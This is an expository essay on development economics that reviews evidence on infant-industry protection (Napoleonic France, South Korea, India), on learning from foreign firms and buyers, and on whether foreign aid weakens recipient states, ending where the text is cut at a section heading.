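In 1806 Napoleon, who lacked the navy to blockade Britain's ports, closed the Continent's ports to British goods. The ban worked much better in the north than in the south. British merchants rerouted their yarn through southern Europe or by unreliable routes through Germany, which made the journey from London much longer for towns near the Channel but hardly changed it for towns in the south. The extra distance worked like a tariff that was high in the north and low in the south, and nobody had set it with cotton spinners in mind. Napoleon disliked their industry because it depended on imported cotton, and in 1810 he offered a million francs to anyone who could invent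 a machine to spin flax.

Juhász compared 88 departments, the administrative districts of the French Empire, in 1803 and 1812. The empire's spindles increased from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, and much of the growth was along the Channel. A department at the 75th percentile of lost access to Britain gained more spindles per person than one at the 25th, and the difference was about equal to the average department's spindles per person in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which were less exposed to British trade, showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that northern France was doing better in every industry.

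The spindles stayed in the north after the war, even though the old trade routes had reopened. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. France's total grew almost fivefold over the same period, so the sheltered departments' lead grew roughly in proportion to the national total. The southern departments lost most of their spindles. The survival of old machines can't explain this, because they were cheap and wore out quickly (an early jenny lasted about ten years). Firms in departments with more spindles because of the blockade also produced more per worker in 1840, which is what we would expect if they were learning from their own practice and from their neighbours. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because the blockade is a fairly weak instrument, like the WTO entries in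 the previous section.

At least some French cotton firms became able to compete without protection, as Mill's test requires. The better evidence for this is exports rather than home sales, because France put tariffs on British cotton goods after 1815 that protected its spinners at home but couldn't help them sell abroad. France was a net importer of cotton goods before the wars and a net exporter by the end of them, and by 1828 cotton goods made up 7.5% of its exports.

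Bastable's test is harder to apply because Juhász did not estimate what the shelter cost. In one northern department, buyers paid two to three times the pre-war London price for yarn, partly because the war had also made raw cotton expensive. She wrote in her 2014 draft that even when temporary protection makes an industry competitive, its effect on welfare is generally ambiguous.

The benefits to the wider economy also faded. In 1860, the departments that had gained more cotton spinning from the blockade had higher industrial output per person, measured by value added. By 1896 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not return. One plausible reason is that cotton spinning was among the most advanced industries in 1812 but fairly ordinary by 1896. Shelter gave these places a lasting position in cotton spinning but did not put them ahead in later industries.

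### South Korea's heavy industries

South Korea's government sheltered its industries on purpose, not as a side effect of a blockade. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would stop giving its Asian allies direct military support. South Korea had no arms industry and a hostile, better-armed neighbour. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee, who had recently made himself a dictator, launched a drive to build up steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. Foreign lenders had been sceptical of earlier plans, and in 1969 the World Bank had helped to block a steel mill because it thought South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel. But Park wanted the capacity to supply his own army if the Americans left, and cheaper steel for consumers mattered less to him.

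According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), the government's main tool in the drive was cheap credit. Half of all domestic lending was subsidised loans for official goals, with interest rates about 5 percentage points below normal. Targeted firms could also choose among several generous tax breaks, and they paid little or no duty on imported materials and machines. Tariffs on competing imports hardly rose. The drive therefore did more to get firms loans that sceptical bankers might have refused than to shield them from foreign rivals, and it relied on the cheap imported inputs that supporters of openness recommend.

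Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of South Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1973. After 1973, output in the targeted industries averaged 128% more than if they had kept pace with the others. A coarser dataset that goes back further gives about 77%. Prices in the targeted industries were nearly 10% lower relative to other industries, which did not shrink.

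Growth on this scale doesn't prove that anyone had become better at the work. The targeted industries also spent 109% more on materials, invested 81% more and employed 64% more people, relative to the others. In Verhoogen's terms, most of the growth came from what firms bought. Value added per worker rose by 17%, but some of that must have come from more machines. In the early 1980s, plants in targeted industries produced 0% to 6% more than others from the same inputs, depending on the estimation method. Lane also found signs that plants learned from experience and from each other, but the evidence that these industries grew is much stronger than the evidence that they became more capable.

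The results for exports were better. Before the drive, the targeted products' share of South Korea's exports averaged only 0.4 times their share of world trade. The government wanted heavy and chemical products to make up half of all exports by 1980, and they passed that mark by 1983. The drive made South Korea about 11 percentage points more likely to become a significant exporter of a targeted product, by the measure that Hidalgo and Hausmann use. Most of this improvement came late, so a study that stopped in 1978 would have missed it.

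After Park was assassinated in 1979, his successors dismantled the cheap loans and tax breaks over the next few years. The targeted industries kept their lead in output until at least 1986, when the data end, and their exports continued to gain ground. This is the best evidence in any of these cases that an industry passed Mill's test. It would be stronger if the data covered more years, because a steelworks built with cheap loans in 1978 would still be producing steel in 1986 even if it had been a bad investment.

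Manufacturers that bought a lot from the targeted industries also benefited. They expanded during the drive, and their export success came mostly after it ended. Suppliers may have done worse. In VoxDev's *Manufacturing revolutions* (2017), an article about his early results, Lane reported that firms selling to the targeted industries lost business to duty-free imports, but the 2025 study finds only limited effects on suppliers.

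Nobody has shown that the drive passed Bastable's test. Lane wrote in 2017 that he had said very little about the programme's "tremendous costs" and took no position on whether the country as a whole was better off. Comparing industries within South Korea can't settle that, because the untargeted industries kept investing and growing but might have grown faster if half the country's credit had not served the government's goals. Some earlier economists thought the drive had held back South Korea's exports compared with those of similar countries.

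### India without shelter

Neither a government like Park's nor a blockade sheltered India's cotton spinners and weavers from foreign competition. Britain ruled the country and allowed almost free trade until the 1920s, while British factories made the cheapest yarn and cloth in the world. *India's De-Industrialization Under British Rule* (Clingingsmith and Williamson, 2004) sets out the standard account of the decline. India's share of world industrial output fell from about 25% in 1750 to 2% in 1900. By the mid-nineteenth century, the country had lost all of its textile export market and much of its home market.

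They blame the decline of Indian manufacturing on two successive forces. In the late eighteenth century, the collapse of the Mughal empire and bad weather made grain expensive, which made Indian manufacturing less competitive. After 1810, British factories made cloth so cheap compared with farm goods that growing crops for export paid better than weaving. This second force does not fit well with Prebisch's argument, because it hurt Indian industry by raising the relative price of the raw materials that India sold.

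India's share of world output would have fallen from 25% to 2% if its output had stayed the same while the world's grew 12.5 times, so the falling share does not show that India made less. Roy (2011) estimated actual quantities in *Consumption of Cotton Cloth in India, 1795-1940*. The early figures are rough because he had to calculate them from the area planted with cotton and an assumed yield per acre.

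| Year | Handloom cloth | Indian factory cloth | Imported cloth | Hand-spun yarn | Indian factory yarn | Cloth used per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 1,065 | 0 | 26 | 161 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 1860 | 1,035 | 0 | 825 | 168 | 0 | 8.0 |
| 1880 | 677 | 122 | 1,334 | 107 | 81 | 8.2 |
| 1900 | 646 | 421 | 2,005 | 0 | 353 | 10.9 |
| 1940 | 1,945 | 3,905 | 579 | 30 | 1,235 | 15.2 |

*Cloth in millions of square yards, yarn in millions of pounds, cloth per person in square yards.*

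Indians used three times as much cloth per person in 1940 as in 1820, so they did well as consumers. Their productive capacity changed differently in spinning than in weaving.

Nagar (2024), in *Essays in the Economic History of India*, estimates that hand-spinning employed 4.5 million people in 1860 and perhaps 0.8 million by 1900. Most of the machines that replaced them were in India. By 1900 Indian factories, with only 133,000 workers, were spinning more than twice as much yarn as India's hand-spinners did in any year in the table. Imported yarn was a small fraction of the total. The country could make far more yarn than before, but millions of people had lost work that, as Nagar points out, paid very little.

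Indian hand-weaving survived competition from imports and Indian factories, though it lost about 0.9 million jobs between 1860 and 1880 as they took over much of the market for plain cloth. Power looms were slow at patterned and coloured cloth because it needed frequent changes of yarn, and factory yarn made the hand-weavers' materials cheaper. By 1900 there were 2.8 million hand-weavers, more than in 1860. The number then fell to 2.1 million by 1940 while output rose, because weavers adopted the flying shuttle, which sends the thread across the loom much faster. On Nagar's figures, output per weaver more than doubled between 1900 and 1940. He puts handloom output in 1900 at 1,144 million square yards, well above Roy's figure, partly because plague had disrupted Bombay's factories that year. Some places did badly despite the national growth in output. Southern Bihar, for instance, seems to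 have had about half as many looms in the early 1940s as around 1810.

Nagar concludes that technology destroyed more of these jobs than trade did, and simulations of an India closed to trade support this conclusion. His estimates also put the great loss of jobs after 1860, whereas Clingingsmith and Williamson think most of the decline was over by then.

Shelter from competitors matters less when a country can buy the know-how it needs. By the early twentieth century, India had built one of the largest factory cotton industries in the world without a tariff. It managed without shelter when southern France couldn't, probably in large part because Britain lifted its ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Indian factory owners bought nearly all their machines abroad and hired many of their first managers and skilled workers there too. French spinners had to work things out for themselves, which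 takes time and customers.

This doesn't show that free trade was best for India. Factory yarn first appears in the table in 1880, about seventy years after the boom in northern France, and imports still supplied more than half of India's cloth in 1900. A tariff in the 1820s might have brought factories sooner, or it might have kept cloth expensive for decades without bringing them. After tariffs were introduced between the world wars, imports fell and factory output more than doubled, but the industry was already huge by then. The Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall told a student who wanted his support for protection that an industry with a quarter of a million workers was not an infant industry.

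### When shelter has no end

From the 1930s, and especially after the Second World War, many governments tried to replace imports with domestic goods, a policy called import substitution. Latin American countries did this on a large scale, as did India after independence. The results have a poor reputation. In an interview for *Testing the infant-industry argument* (Smith, 2018), Juhász said industrial policy had coincided with growth miracles in South Korea and Taiwan and with stagnation in Latin America. Lane wrote that such policies in Latin America and Africa are widely thought to have had little effect, often because people used them to enrich themselves.

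Growth rates alone are weak evidence. Brazil and Mexico grew quickly for decades under import substitution, then stagnated after a debt crisis in the 1980s that was only partly due to that policy. Evidence from Chilean factories is more telling. After Chile opened to trade, plants that now faced imports improved more than plants that faced none, which suggests that their managers had been passing up improvements. India kept high tariffs for more than forty years after independence, which shielded its textile firms from foreign rivals. But the government also restricted investment in power looms to protect hand-weavers' jobs, which left the firms little freedom to expand.

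The yarn example shows why permanent shelter could discourage learning. Suppose an owner has no rivals at home, and the government has said it will keep the $4 tariff for as long as the industry needs it. Her cost is $13 and she sells at $14, so she makes $1 a kilo. If she cut her cost to $10, the government would remove the tariff, the price would fall to $10 and she would make nothing. She is better off staying at $13 and lobbying to keep the tariff. The governments Bräutigam describes face a similar problem when they lose aid because they collect taxes better. If the owner believed that the tariff would end in five years whatever happened, she would have to reach $10 by then or close.

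An end date is therefore one likely reason some shelter worked, but nobody had planned the end in either of the successful cases. France's shelter ended when Napoleon lost a war, and South Korea's ended after Park was murdered. In France, the peacetime government then brought in tariffs. These cases show that an industry can survive losing its shelter, but not that governments can be relied on to remove it, which is probably rarer.

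Export targets may also have helped South Korea. The owner in the example can charge $14 at home but not abroad, so exporting forces her to lower her cost. Exports also give officials a measure of progress that is harder to fake than a report on the factory's performance. Cheap loans can let a firm export at a loss for a while, so it matters that South Korea's exports kept gaining after the loans stopped.

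The government also needs to be able to withdraw support from firms that fail. A tariff protects every producer in an industry, including the worst, whereas a lender can refuse to renew a loan to a single firm. Park's government controlled most of the banks and had chosen the industries itself, for military reasons, without much pressure from their owners. Alice Amsden, an American economist who studied South Korean firms in the 1980s, thought this power over firms was central. In her account, the state demanded results in return for its subsidies and punished firms that didn't deliver.

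All three explanations are plausible, but they rest on comparing a few countries that differed in many other ways. South Korea had both export targets and a powerful government, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Lane doubts that many low-income countries have the administrative capacity to run such a programme. If he is right, a state needs a good deal of capacity before it can use shelter to build capacity in its firms.

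Juhász is cautious about using her own results to justify protection. She told Smith that the infant-industry argument only works for countries behind the technological frontier. American steelmakers, for example, can hardly claim to need a tariff because they never had a chance to learn to make steel. France in 1806 was only a little behind and had most of what cotton spinning required except experience. Where the other conditions are missing, she thinks shelter may be a very blunt tool. Britain tried to keep its machines and engineers from the French, but multinational firms now move both around the world fairly freely, so a country today may be able to catch up faster by working with people who already have the expertise.

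## Does working directly with stronger firms pass on their know-how?

French cotton spinners had to work things out for themselves because Britain kept its machines and engineers at home. A workshop today may be able to sell to a foreign firm that points out flaws in its product. Firms with foreign customers tend to be more productive, but this may be because better firms win those customers, so the best test is to assign foreign customers to firms at random.

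### Export orders by lottery

Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017), in *Exporting and Firm Performance*, ran an experiment with rug makers in Fowa, a town in northern Egypt. (Atkin also worked on the study of complex products and WTO entry described earlier.) An American charity and a local rug trader found buyers in rich countries, and the researchers drew lots to decide which small workshops could fill the orders. Most of the workshops were one man and his loom. The trader gave the winners a first order, and more if their work was good enough. Most of the others kept selling within Egypt.

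The winners' profits were 16–26% higher than those of the other workshops. Their rugs were much better, but they wove less per hour. The weavers might have learned something, or they might have been taking more care because foreign customers paid for it. Suppose a weaver can make a rug that scores 3 out of 5 in four hours, or one that scores 4 in six hours. If exporting makes the better rug worth the extra time, his quality goes up and his output per hour goes down, although he is no more skilled than before. He has learned something if he can now make the better rug in four hours.

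To tell the two apart, the researchers set up a workshop and asked weavers from both groups to make the same rug, a design for the Egyptian market, using the same yarn and the same type of loom. Experts scored the rugs without knowing who had made them. The exporters' rugs were better and had taken no longer to make.

Two other findings support the explanation that the exporters learned. Quality rose gradually as they filled more orders, whereas a decision to take more care should have improved the rugs at once. The trader also discussed particular faults with the weavers, such as uneven corners, and quality rose most on the points they had discussed. So the weavers were using information from the buyers' side as well as getting more practice.

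This experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence on capacity, because a lottery decided which weavers had contact with the buyer and the researchers then tested what they could do without the buyer's help. But it covers only one craft in one town. It shows what the weavers learned from exporting, but they needed a charity and an established trader to find their customers, so it doesn't show that they could have become exporters alone.

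### Selling to multinationals in Costa Rica

Researchers can't randomly choose which firms supply a multinational, but detailed records can partly make up for that. Costa Rica has attracted many multinationals since Intel arrived in 1997, and its firms must tell the tax authority about every customer and supplier with whom they do more than about $4,200 of business a year. Alfaro-Ureña, Manelici and Vasquez (2021), in *The Effects of Joining Multinational Supply Chains*, used these reports to follow 3,697 domestic firms that first sold to a multinational between 2010 and 2015. The suppliers had 17 workers on average and the multinationals had 481. First-year sales to the multinational averaged $62,400, about a fifth of the supplier's total sales that year.

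The researchers compared each new supplier with firms in the same industry and province that were not then starting to supply a multinational. The two groups had followed similar paths over the previous four years. Four years after the first sale, the new suppliers' sales were 33% higher, their workforces 26% larger and their total factor productivity 4–9% higher than they would otherwise have been. In Verhoogen's terms, the firms were buying a lot more inputs and had become somewhat more capable of using them.

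A firm might win such a contract because it was already about to improve, for example after hiring a talented manager. The results held when the researchers left out firms that had recently hired a new manager or anyone who had worked for a multinational. They also compared winners with runners-up on shortlists of similar local firms that a government agency draws up for multinationals. The winners did better, though there were few cases.

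The researchers tested whether any big order would have had the same effect. They matched firms that had begun selling to a multinational with similar firms that had begun selling to the government, a large domestic company or a domestic exporter. Both groups became more productive, but the firms with domestic customers gained less and had lost that gain by the third year, while the firms selling to multinationals kept theirs.

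Measured productivity could also rise because a firm with a famous customer can charge more. That is probably not the main explanation, since multinationals usually expected suppliers to improve quality without raising prices, and 58% of suppliers said they usually charged multinational and domestic buyers the same for the same order. But the study had no direct data on prices and quality, so higher prices from a better reputation may account for some of the 4–9% rise.

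Some suppliers gained much more than others. Manufacturers' productivity rose about twice as much as that of service firms and retailers, while farms' productivity did not rise. Only firms whose first deal was larger than the median gained. Gains were also larger when the multinational's local branch was smaller. The researchers suggest that larger branches have more suppliers to choose from and so invest less in each one.

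### Suppliers and rivals

A multinational benefits if its suppliers improve, because it gets better or cheaper parts. It has no such reason to help its competitors, and it can keep them from learning by guarding its designs and paying its staff enough to stay. Local suppliers should therefore learn more from a foreign firm than local competitors do.

Javorcik (2004) tested this in *Does Foreign Direct Investment Increase the Productivity of Domestic Firms?*, using data on about 2,000 to 2,700 Lithuanian manufacturers a year from 1996 to 2000. The data did not show which firms sold to which, so she estimated each industry's contact with foreign customers. For example, bottle makers might sell 40% of their output to breweries and the rest to dairies. If foreigners own half of the brewing industry and none of the dairy industry, the bottle makers' contact is 20%.

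In Lithuania, when an industry's contact with foreign customers rose by 4 percentage points, its domestic firms produced about 15% more from the same inputs. Foreign investment in a firm's own industry had no reliable effect. Suppliers benefited only from projects that foreigners owned jointly with Lithuanians, probably because these projects bought more of their materials locally. In a survey in neighbouring Latvia, more than half of the partly foreign-owned firms bought inputs locally, compared with 9% of the wholly foreign-owned ones.

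The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Average contact rose from 3.6% to 8.1% over the period, which implies that a typical domestic firm's productivity rose by more than 15% in four years just because foreigners had invested in its customers' industries. In Costa Rica, firms that won a multinational customer gained 4–9% over the same length of time. The effect on a whole industry, including many firms that never dealt with a foreign buyer, is unlikely to be larger. When Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues calculated Javorcik's kind of measure for Costa Rica, it predicted less than 1% of the real links between firms and multinationals and was not significantly related to productivity.

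In Venezuela, local rivals did worse than in Lithuania. *Do domestic firms benefit from foreign direct investment?* (Aitken and Harrison, 1994) followed more than 4,000 Venezuelan firms from 1975 to 1989. Plants became more productive as foreigners took larger stakes in them, but plants with no foreign owner became less productive as foreign investment grew. The published version, *Do Domestic Firms Benefit From Direct Foreign Investment?* (1999), adds that the gain from foreign ownership was reliable only for small plants, and that the net effect of the gains and losses was very small.

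The domestic plants could have become less productive without anyone losing a skill. Suppose a paint factory needs 10 people, such as guards and bookkeepers, however much it sells, plus one more for every 100 tins it makes a day. At 4,000 tins a day it employs 50 people, or 80 tins per worker. If a foreign company takes half its customers, it needs 30 people to make 2,000 tins, or about 67 per worker. Output per worker has fallen by a sixth, but the remaining workers can mix paint as well as before. Aitken and Harrison explained the losses this way. Capacity could erode later if the factory closes or its chemists leave for work that doesn't involve paint.

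The same arithmetic works in a supplier's favour when new orders let it spread those 10 people over more tins. The Costa Rican comparison with other large customers is especially useful here because big domestic orders should also have spread these costs, but the productivity gains from them did not last. Javorcik also took account of demand from customers' industries.

Many studies of foreign investment have looked for a single effect on all domestic firms. *Much Ado about Nothing?*, a review of research on rich, poor and formerly communist countries, found that robust support for positive spillovers was "at best, mixed". This is probably partly because the studies often concentrated on competitors, the firms with which foreign investors have least reason to share their know-how. Governments that subsidise a foreign factory in the hope of spillovers would do better to ask what it will buy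 locally than how advanced its technology is.

### Making foreign carmakers take a partner

China tried to make foreign firms teach their competitors. For decades, a foreign company that wanted to make cars there had to form a joint venture with a Chinese carmaker and could own no more than half of it. The Chinese partner usually also sold cars under its own brands, so the foreign company was working with a rival. Goldberg and Ruta credit this kind of bargain, market access in return for technology, with helping China catch up quickly.

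Jie Bai, Panle Jia Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li studied whether the know-how reached the Chinese partners' own cars. Using surveys in which car buyers rated their vehicles on many aspects of quality, they tested whether a Chinese partner's own brands became relatively good in the areas where its foreign partner's cars were especially good, such as fuel consumption. This pattern would indicate learning from a particular partner rather than a general improvement in Chinese cars. They found the pattern, and much of the learning came through the job changes and shared suppliers mentioned earlier.

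They also found that most of the improvement in Chinese cars would have happened without the forced partnerships. Workers and parts makers also carried know-how to Chinese carmakers that had no ownership link with the foreign firm. Geely and BYD, two of the country's most successful carmakers, developed largely outside these partnerships.

A partnership can even weaken a firm's incentive to learn. When China tightened its fuel-economy rules in the late 2000s, carmakers could comply by developing better engines or by making smaller, less powerful cars. The economist Sabrina Howell found that Chinese firms mainly made cheaper, less powerful cars, and that firms with foreign partners did so more than those without. She argued that joint ventures reduced the incentive to innovate. A Chinese company that receives about half the profit on a popular foreign model has little to gain from designing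 a competitor. It is somewhat like the Kuwaitis who lent their names to foreigners' businesses in return for a share, though the Chinese company also has engineers on site who could learn from the foreign ones.

The two findings are compatible, because a firm can pick up know-how from a partner and still have less reason to use it.

### Good jobs that shorten schooling

Contact with foreign firms also changes what people learn before they start work. Between 1986 and 2000, as Mexico opened to trade, export factories spread through much of the country and offered steady work to people with little education. David Atkin studied the effect on schooling in *Endogenous Skill Acquisition and Export Manufacturing in Mexico* (2016).

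Towns with export factories differ from towns without them in many ways, so he compared people from the same area who turned 16, the legal age for factory work, when a large factory was hiring with those who turned 16 a few years before or after. Those who turned 16 during the hiring left school earlier on average. For every 25 jobs the factories created, about one student left after grade 9 instead of staying until grade 12.

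New jobs affect schooling by raising the wages a student gives up to stay in school and by changing what she can earn afterwards. Suppose she could earn $120 a month in local shops without a diploma, and $180 with one.

| Jobs in the town | Monthly wage without a diploma | Monthly wage with a diploma | Wages given up by staying three more years | Extra earnings per year afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
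| Shops only | $120 | $180 | $4,320 | $720 |
| Shops and a factory that pays everyone $200 | $200 | $200 | $7,200 | $0 |
| Shops and a call centre that pays $300 but requires a diploma | $120 | $300 | $4,320 | $2,160 |

With only the shops, she recovers the lost wages in six years. Once the factory opens, staying at school costs more and earns her nothing extra. The call centre pays even more than the factory, but it makes school a better investment because she recovers the lost wages in two years.

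Evidence from India fits the last row. Emily Oster and Bryce Millett Steinberg studied call centres and similar businesses that served foreign companies and hired educated English speakers. When one opened near a school, enrolment rose by about 5.7%, with the whole increase in schools that taught in English. Foreign demand for workers shortened schooling in Mexico but increased it in India, most likely because the Indian employers paid for skills that schools taught.

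The Mexican result does not prove that the factories reduced the country's overall capacity. Atkin measured schooling, and a 16-year-old on an assembly line also learns things, such as how to keep a machine running. If those jobs taught much, 25 of them might make up for one student losing three years of school. But a student who leaves at 16 will have a harder time moving into an office or a technical trade if the factory closes when she is 35. Her income at 17 would not show this, since she is earning more than her friends who are still at school.

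### Knowing enough to learn

A customer's advice is useful only to someone who understands it. If a buyer says that the threads on a loom are too loose, an experienced weaver can tighten them, but someone who has never used a loom wouldn't know how. Economists call the skill that a person or firm must already have to learn from a stronger partner "absorptive capacity". Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, who popularised the term in 1990, defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to use. They thought this ability came largely from related knowledge that the firm already had.

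If the idea is right, skilled firms should learn more from contact than unskilled ones. But the firms furthest behind have the most to learn. The greatest gains may therefore go to firms that know enough to follow the advice but do not already do what it recommends.

The Egyptian and Costa Rican results are consistent with this, but they hardly test it. The Egyptian lottery was held among working rug weavers, and the multinationals in Costa Rica chose their own suppliers, presumably avoiding firms that could not do the work. The Costa Rican suppliers did gain more from multinationals based in richer countries with better management. This suggests that having a far more advanced customer helps, at least for suppliers good enough to win the contract.

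Comparing countries gives a slightly better test. Javorcik chose Lithuania partly because its skilled workforce made spillovers more likely. In the 1990s the country had 2,031 research scientists and engineers per million people, nearly as many as South Korea, while Brazil had 168. She also cites studies in which domestic firms in Britain and the United States learned from foreign competitors, unlike domestic firms in Venezuela. Firms in rich countries may know enough to copy a rival that isn't trying to teach them.

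But prior skill is not enough by itself. Lithuanian firms had skilled staff whether they supplied foreign companies or competed with them, and only the suppliers reliably gained. Studies of the Czech Republic, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania, which also had well-educated workforces, found either no benefit or a loss for foreign firms' local competitors. In all these countries, whether a firm supplied foreign companies or competed with them seems to have mattered at least as much as its staff's existing skills.

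Researchers often assume absorptive capacity instead of measuring it. For example, a World Bank paper described in tralac's *FDI spillovers and high-growth firms in developing countries* treats rapid job growth as a sign that a firm has high absorptive capacity. But a firm may be growing quickly because it has already learned from foreigners. Researchers could test the idea better by measuring skills before any contact, or by training a random half of a group of workshops and then introducing all of them to the same buyers. Absorptive capacity is a sensible idea, but without such a test, these studies support it only indirectly.

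### Why suppliers and weavers learned

Contact built skill most clearly where the weaker party did the difficult part of the work itself. The Egyptian trader described the faults in a rug, but the weaver had to correct them at his own loom. In Costa Rica, 69% of multinationals said they gave new suppliers explicit support, such as blueprints, factory visits and advice. Only 44% of suppliers said they had received any, and suppliers thought they had done most of the adapting alone. One owner said it was "as if being thrown into the water without knowing how to swim". Half of the suppliers improved their management or organisation, and 62% expanded what they sold, often with better products. But 44% hired more highly skilled workers, so some of the new ability came from people who could quit. By contrast, a Chinese carmaker that earned its share from a foreign design could leave the design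 work to its partner.

The successful learners also had someone to tell them whether their work was good. Javorcik describes a Czech maker of aluminium castings whose first multinational customer sent staff to its factory for two days every month to improve quality control. But feedback from just any customer may not be enough. Costa Rican exporters presumably complained about bad parts too, yet firms that began selling to them made only small, brief gains. Multinationals may know more about how to fix faults, or be less willing to accept them.

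Finally, the learners could use their new skills for other customers. The Czech firm applied the same quality checks to production lines that did not supply the multinational, and made fewer defective parts. The Egyptian weavers also made better domestic rugs. In Costa Rica, new suppliers at first sold 19% less to everyone else, because they could not expand quickly enough to serve both the multinational and their old customers. Four years later they were selling 20% more to others than they would have without the contract, mostly to new customers, who tended to be larger and to keep their suppliers longer. Many of these firms would therefore have had a better business than before, even if the multinational had closed its local factory.

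Nobody has tested these conditions separately. The Costa Rican researchers point out that improvements in products, management and reputation arrived together, and that separating them would take a controlled experiment. Learning was also expensive. Most of the suppliers interviewed in person had lost money on a deal with a multinational, usually one of their first, and had to absorb most unexpected costs to keep the customer happy. A firm with little cash might not survive those early deals, even if it could learn from them.

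## Does foreign aid weaken the states that receive it?

A multinational that buys parts from a local workshop needs the workshop to be able to make them, but a donor that wants children vaccinated can send its own staff instead of relying on the health ministry. Aid can therefore improve a service without anyone in the ministry learning to provide it. *Foreign Aid, Institutions, and Governance in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Bräutigam and Knack, 2004) reports that in 1999 aid was equivalent to more than half of government spending in 17 African countries, and to 99% in Rwanda. Aid on that scale could train many nurses and tax inspectors, or it could pay other people to do their jobs.

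### How donors end up doing the work

Running a project directly is often the easiest way for a donor to make it succeed. In Mali between 1985 and 1995, most donors set up their own project offices instead of working through ministries, and the World Bank and the American aid agency did so for every project there. Such an office may build a good road, but the officials in the roads ministry get no practice at choosing a contractor or refusing to pay for bad work.

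The same can happen with policy. Bräutigam and Knack cite a World Bank study that found Zambian ministries became passive once they understood that donors meant to set policy. Officials who objected would only have delayed the money.

Donors also send experts. Goldsmith (2001), in *Foreign Aid and Statehood in Africa*, cites a United Nations estimate that more than 40,000 foreign technical staff were living in Africa in the early 1990s. He thinks their presence makes it harder for governments to take aid and keep governing badly. He may be right, but a ministry has not gained capacity if it works well because foreigners are running it.

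Donors that work through ministries create a lot of paperwork. Each project needs its own oversight and reports, yet in 1990 Burundi's entire public sector had one qualified accountant, and Mali's had six. In one country, a donor study recommended cutting the number of aid projects from 800 to 300 or 400, but three years later there were 2,000. Some senior officials in Ghana spent as much as 44 weeks a year on visits from donors checking on their projects.

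Aid projects also need local staff, and they can pay far more than the government. A donor-funded farming project in Kenya hired seven economists out of the civil service at $3,000–6,000 a month, when government salaries were about $250.

Aid can also shrink the tax base. Foreign experts rarely pay local income tax, and aid projects import vehicles duty-free. At one point Tanzania's government was paying $100 million in taxable wages, while aid-funded experts earned $200 million tax-free. This effect is separate from the argument that aid gives a government less reason to collect taxes.

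Aid meant to build institutions may produce only mimicry. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study why reforms fail, compare this to harmless snakes that look like poisonous ones. A government can pass a modern procurement law in a month and get credit from donors straight away. Teaching officials to apply it could take twenty years, and nobody abroad may notice the difference. *Aid Dependence and the Quality of Governance* (Knack 2001) reports that Sweden spent large sums over 15 years on Tanzania's ability to audit its accounts, with no effect on the government's accountability for its spending. Governments can also adopt reforms in name only without much help from donors. Zambia introduced a rule that it could spend only revenue it had already raised, but officials soon got around it by making suppliers and civil servants take promissory notes instead of cash.

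Aid doesn't always weaken the state that receives it. Knack also describes a $100,000 American project that bought computers for Costa Rica's constitutional court and hired clerks to support its seven judges. The number of cases the court heard each year rose dramatically. The judges already knew how to decide cases, and the aid removed something that was slowing them down.

Most of these stories come from people trying to explain why aid fails, so they are a poor guide to how often it does. To estimate that, we need studies that compare places that received more aid with places that received less.

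### A charity hires the village health worker

Ashraf Ghani, Afghanistan's finance minister and later its president, complained that aid organisations had taken his best people within six months by offering them 40 to 100 times what he could pay. The public didn't necessarily lose anything, since the same people might do more good for a charity than for a ministry. In *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020) were able to test whether the public loses from such hiring, because a large foreign charity had chosen at random which villages to enter.

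In 2009 Uganda's government tried to recruit two volunteers in every village to visit pregnant women and young children at home, give them advice and basic medicines, and send them to a clinic if necessary. By 2010, 73 of the 127 villages in the study had one and the other 54 had none. That June the charity started a similar programme in 66 of the villages. Its workers also sold goods such as soap and condoms on commission, which earned them about $19 a month.

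The charity found one worker in nearly every village it entered. Where the government already had a volunteer, the charity hired that person about half the time. Two and a half years later, the researchers compared the villages the charity had entered with those it had not.

| Change after the charity arrived | Village had no government worker | Charity hired the government's worker | Charity hired somebody else |
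|---|---|---|---|
| Households that got care from any health worker (percentage points) | +33 | −24 | +7 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | −84 | +64 | −39 |

In villages without any health worker, about 117 infants died per 1,000 births, so the charity saved many lives where nobody else was doing the job. Where it hired the government's volunteer, infant deaths rose to about that level.

The lottery determined which villages the charity entered, but not whom it hired there. The charity was more likely to hire the government's worker in smaller villages, which may have differed in other ways, so the last two columns are less certain than the first. Combining those two columns gives a more reliable result. Across all villages that already had a government worker, the charity's arrival reduced the share of households that got any care from about 59% to 45%.

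Care got worse even though the same person was providing it and was now paid. Government volunteers in similar areas spent about ten hours a week on health work. The charity's workers put in 13 hours, but only three to five went on free care, because they earned money by selling. These figures are rough and come from separate surveys, but they suggest that the way the charity paid its workers caused much of the harm. A charity that paid for home visits might have got a better result.

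The government lost capacity in these villages because it lost the volunteers who knew how to treat sick children and had no means of replacing them, not because anyone forgot the skill. The clinics responsible for the volunteers were so short of staff that most didn't keep track of who had left.

Schooling also suffered in the villages where the government had no health worker. The share of households reporting that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell from 89% to 84%. Deserranno and colleagues suspect that the charity was hiring teachers part-time. They had no data on teachers to confirm this, but it is plausible because few people in these villages had the education for either job. Even among the charity's own workers, only 24% had finished secondary school.

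The published version, *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (2025), emphasizes this scarcity. The charity hired a second person and added to the government's work where skilled people were relatively plentiful, but hired away the government's worker where they were scarce. So the states with the least capacity are probably the most likely to lose it this way. The study can't show whether more people would eventually have trained for these jobs, because the charity later moved into the remaining villages and left no comparison group.

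### What comparisons between countries show

Evidence from Uganda's villages can't show what aid does to a finance ministry or a court. Researchers have to compare whole countries to learn that, and donors don't randomly choose which countries get aid.

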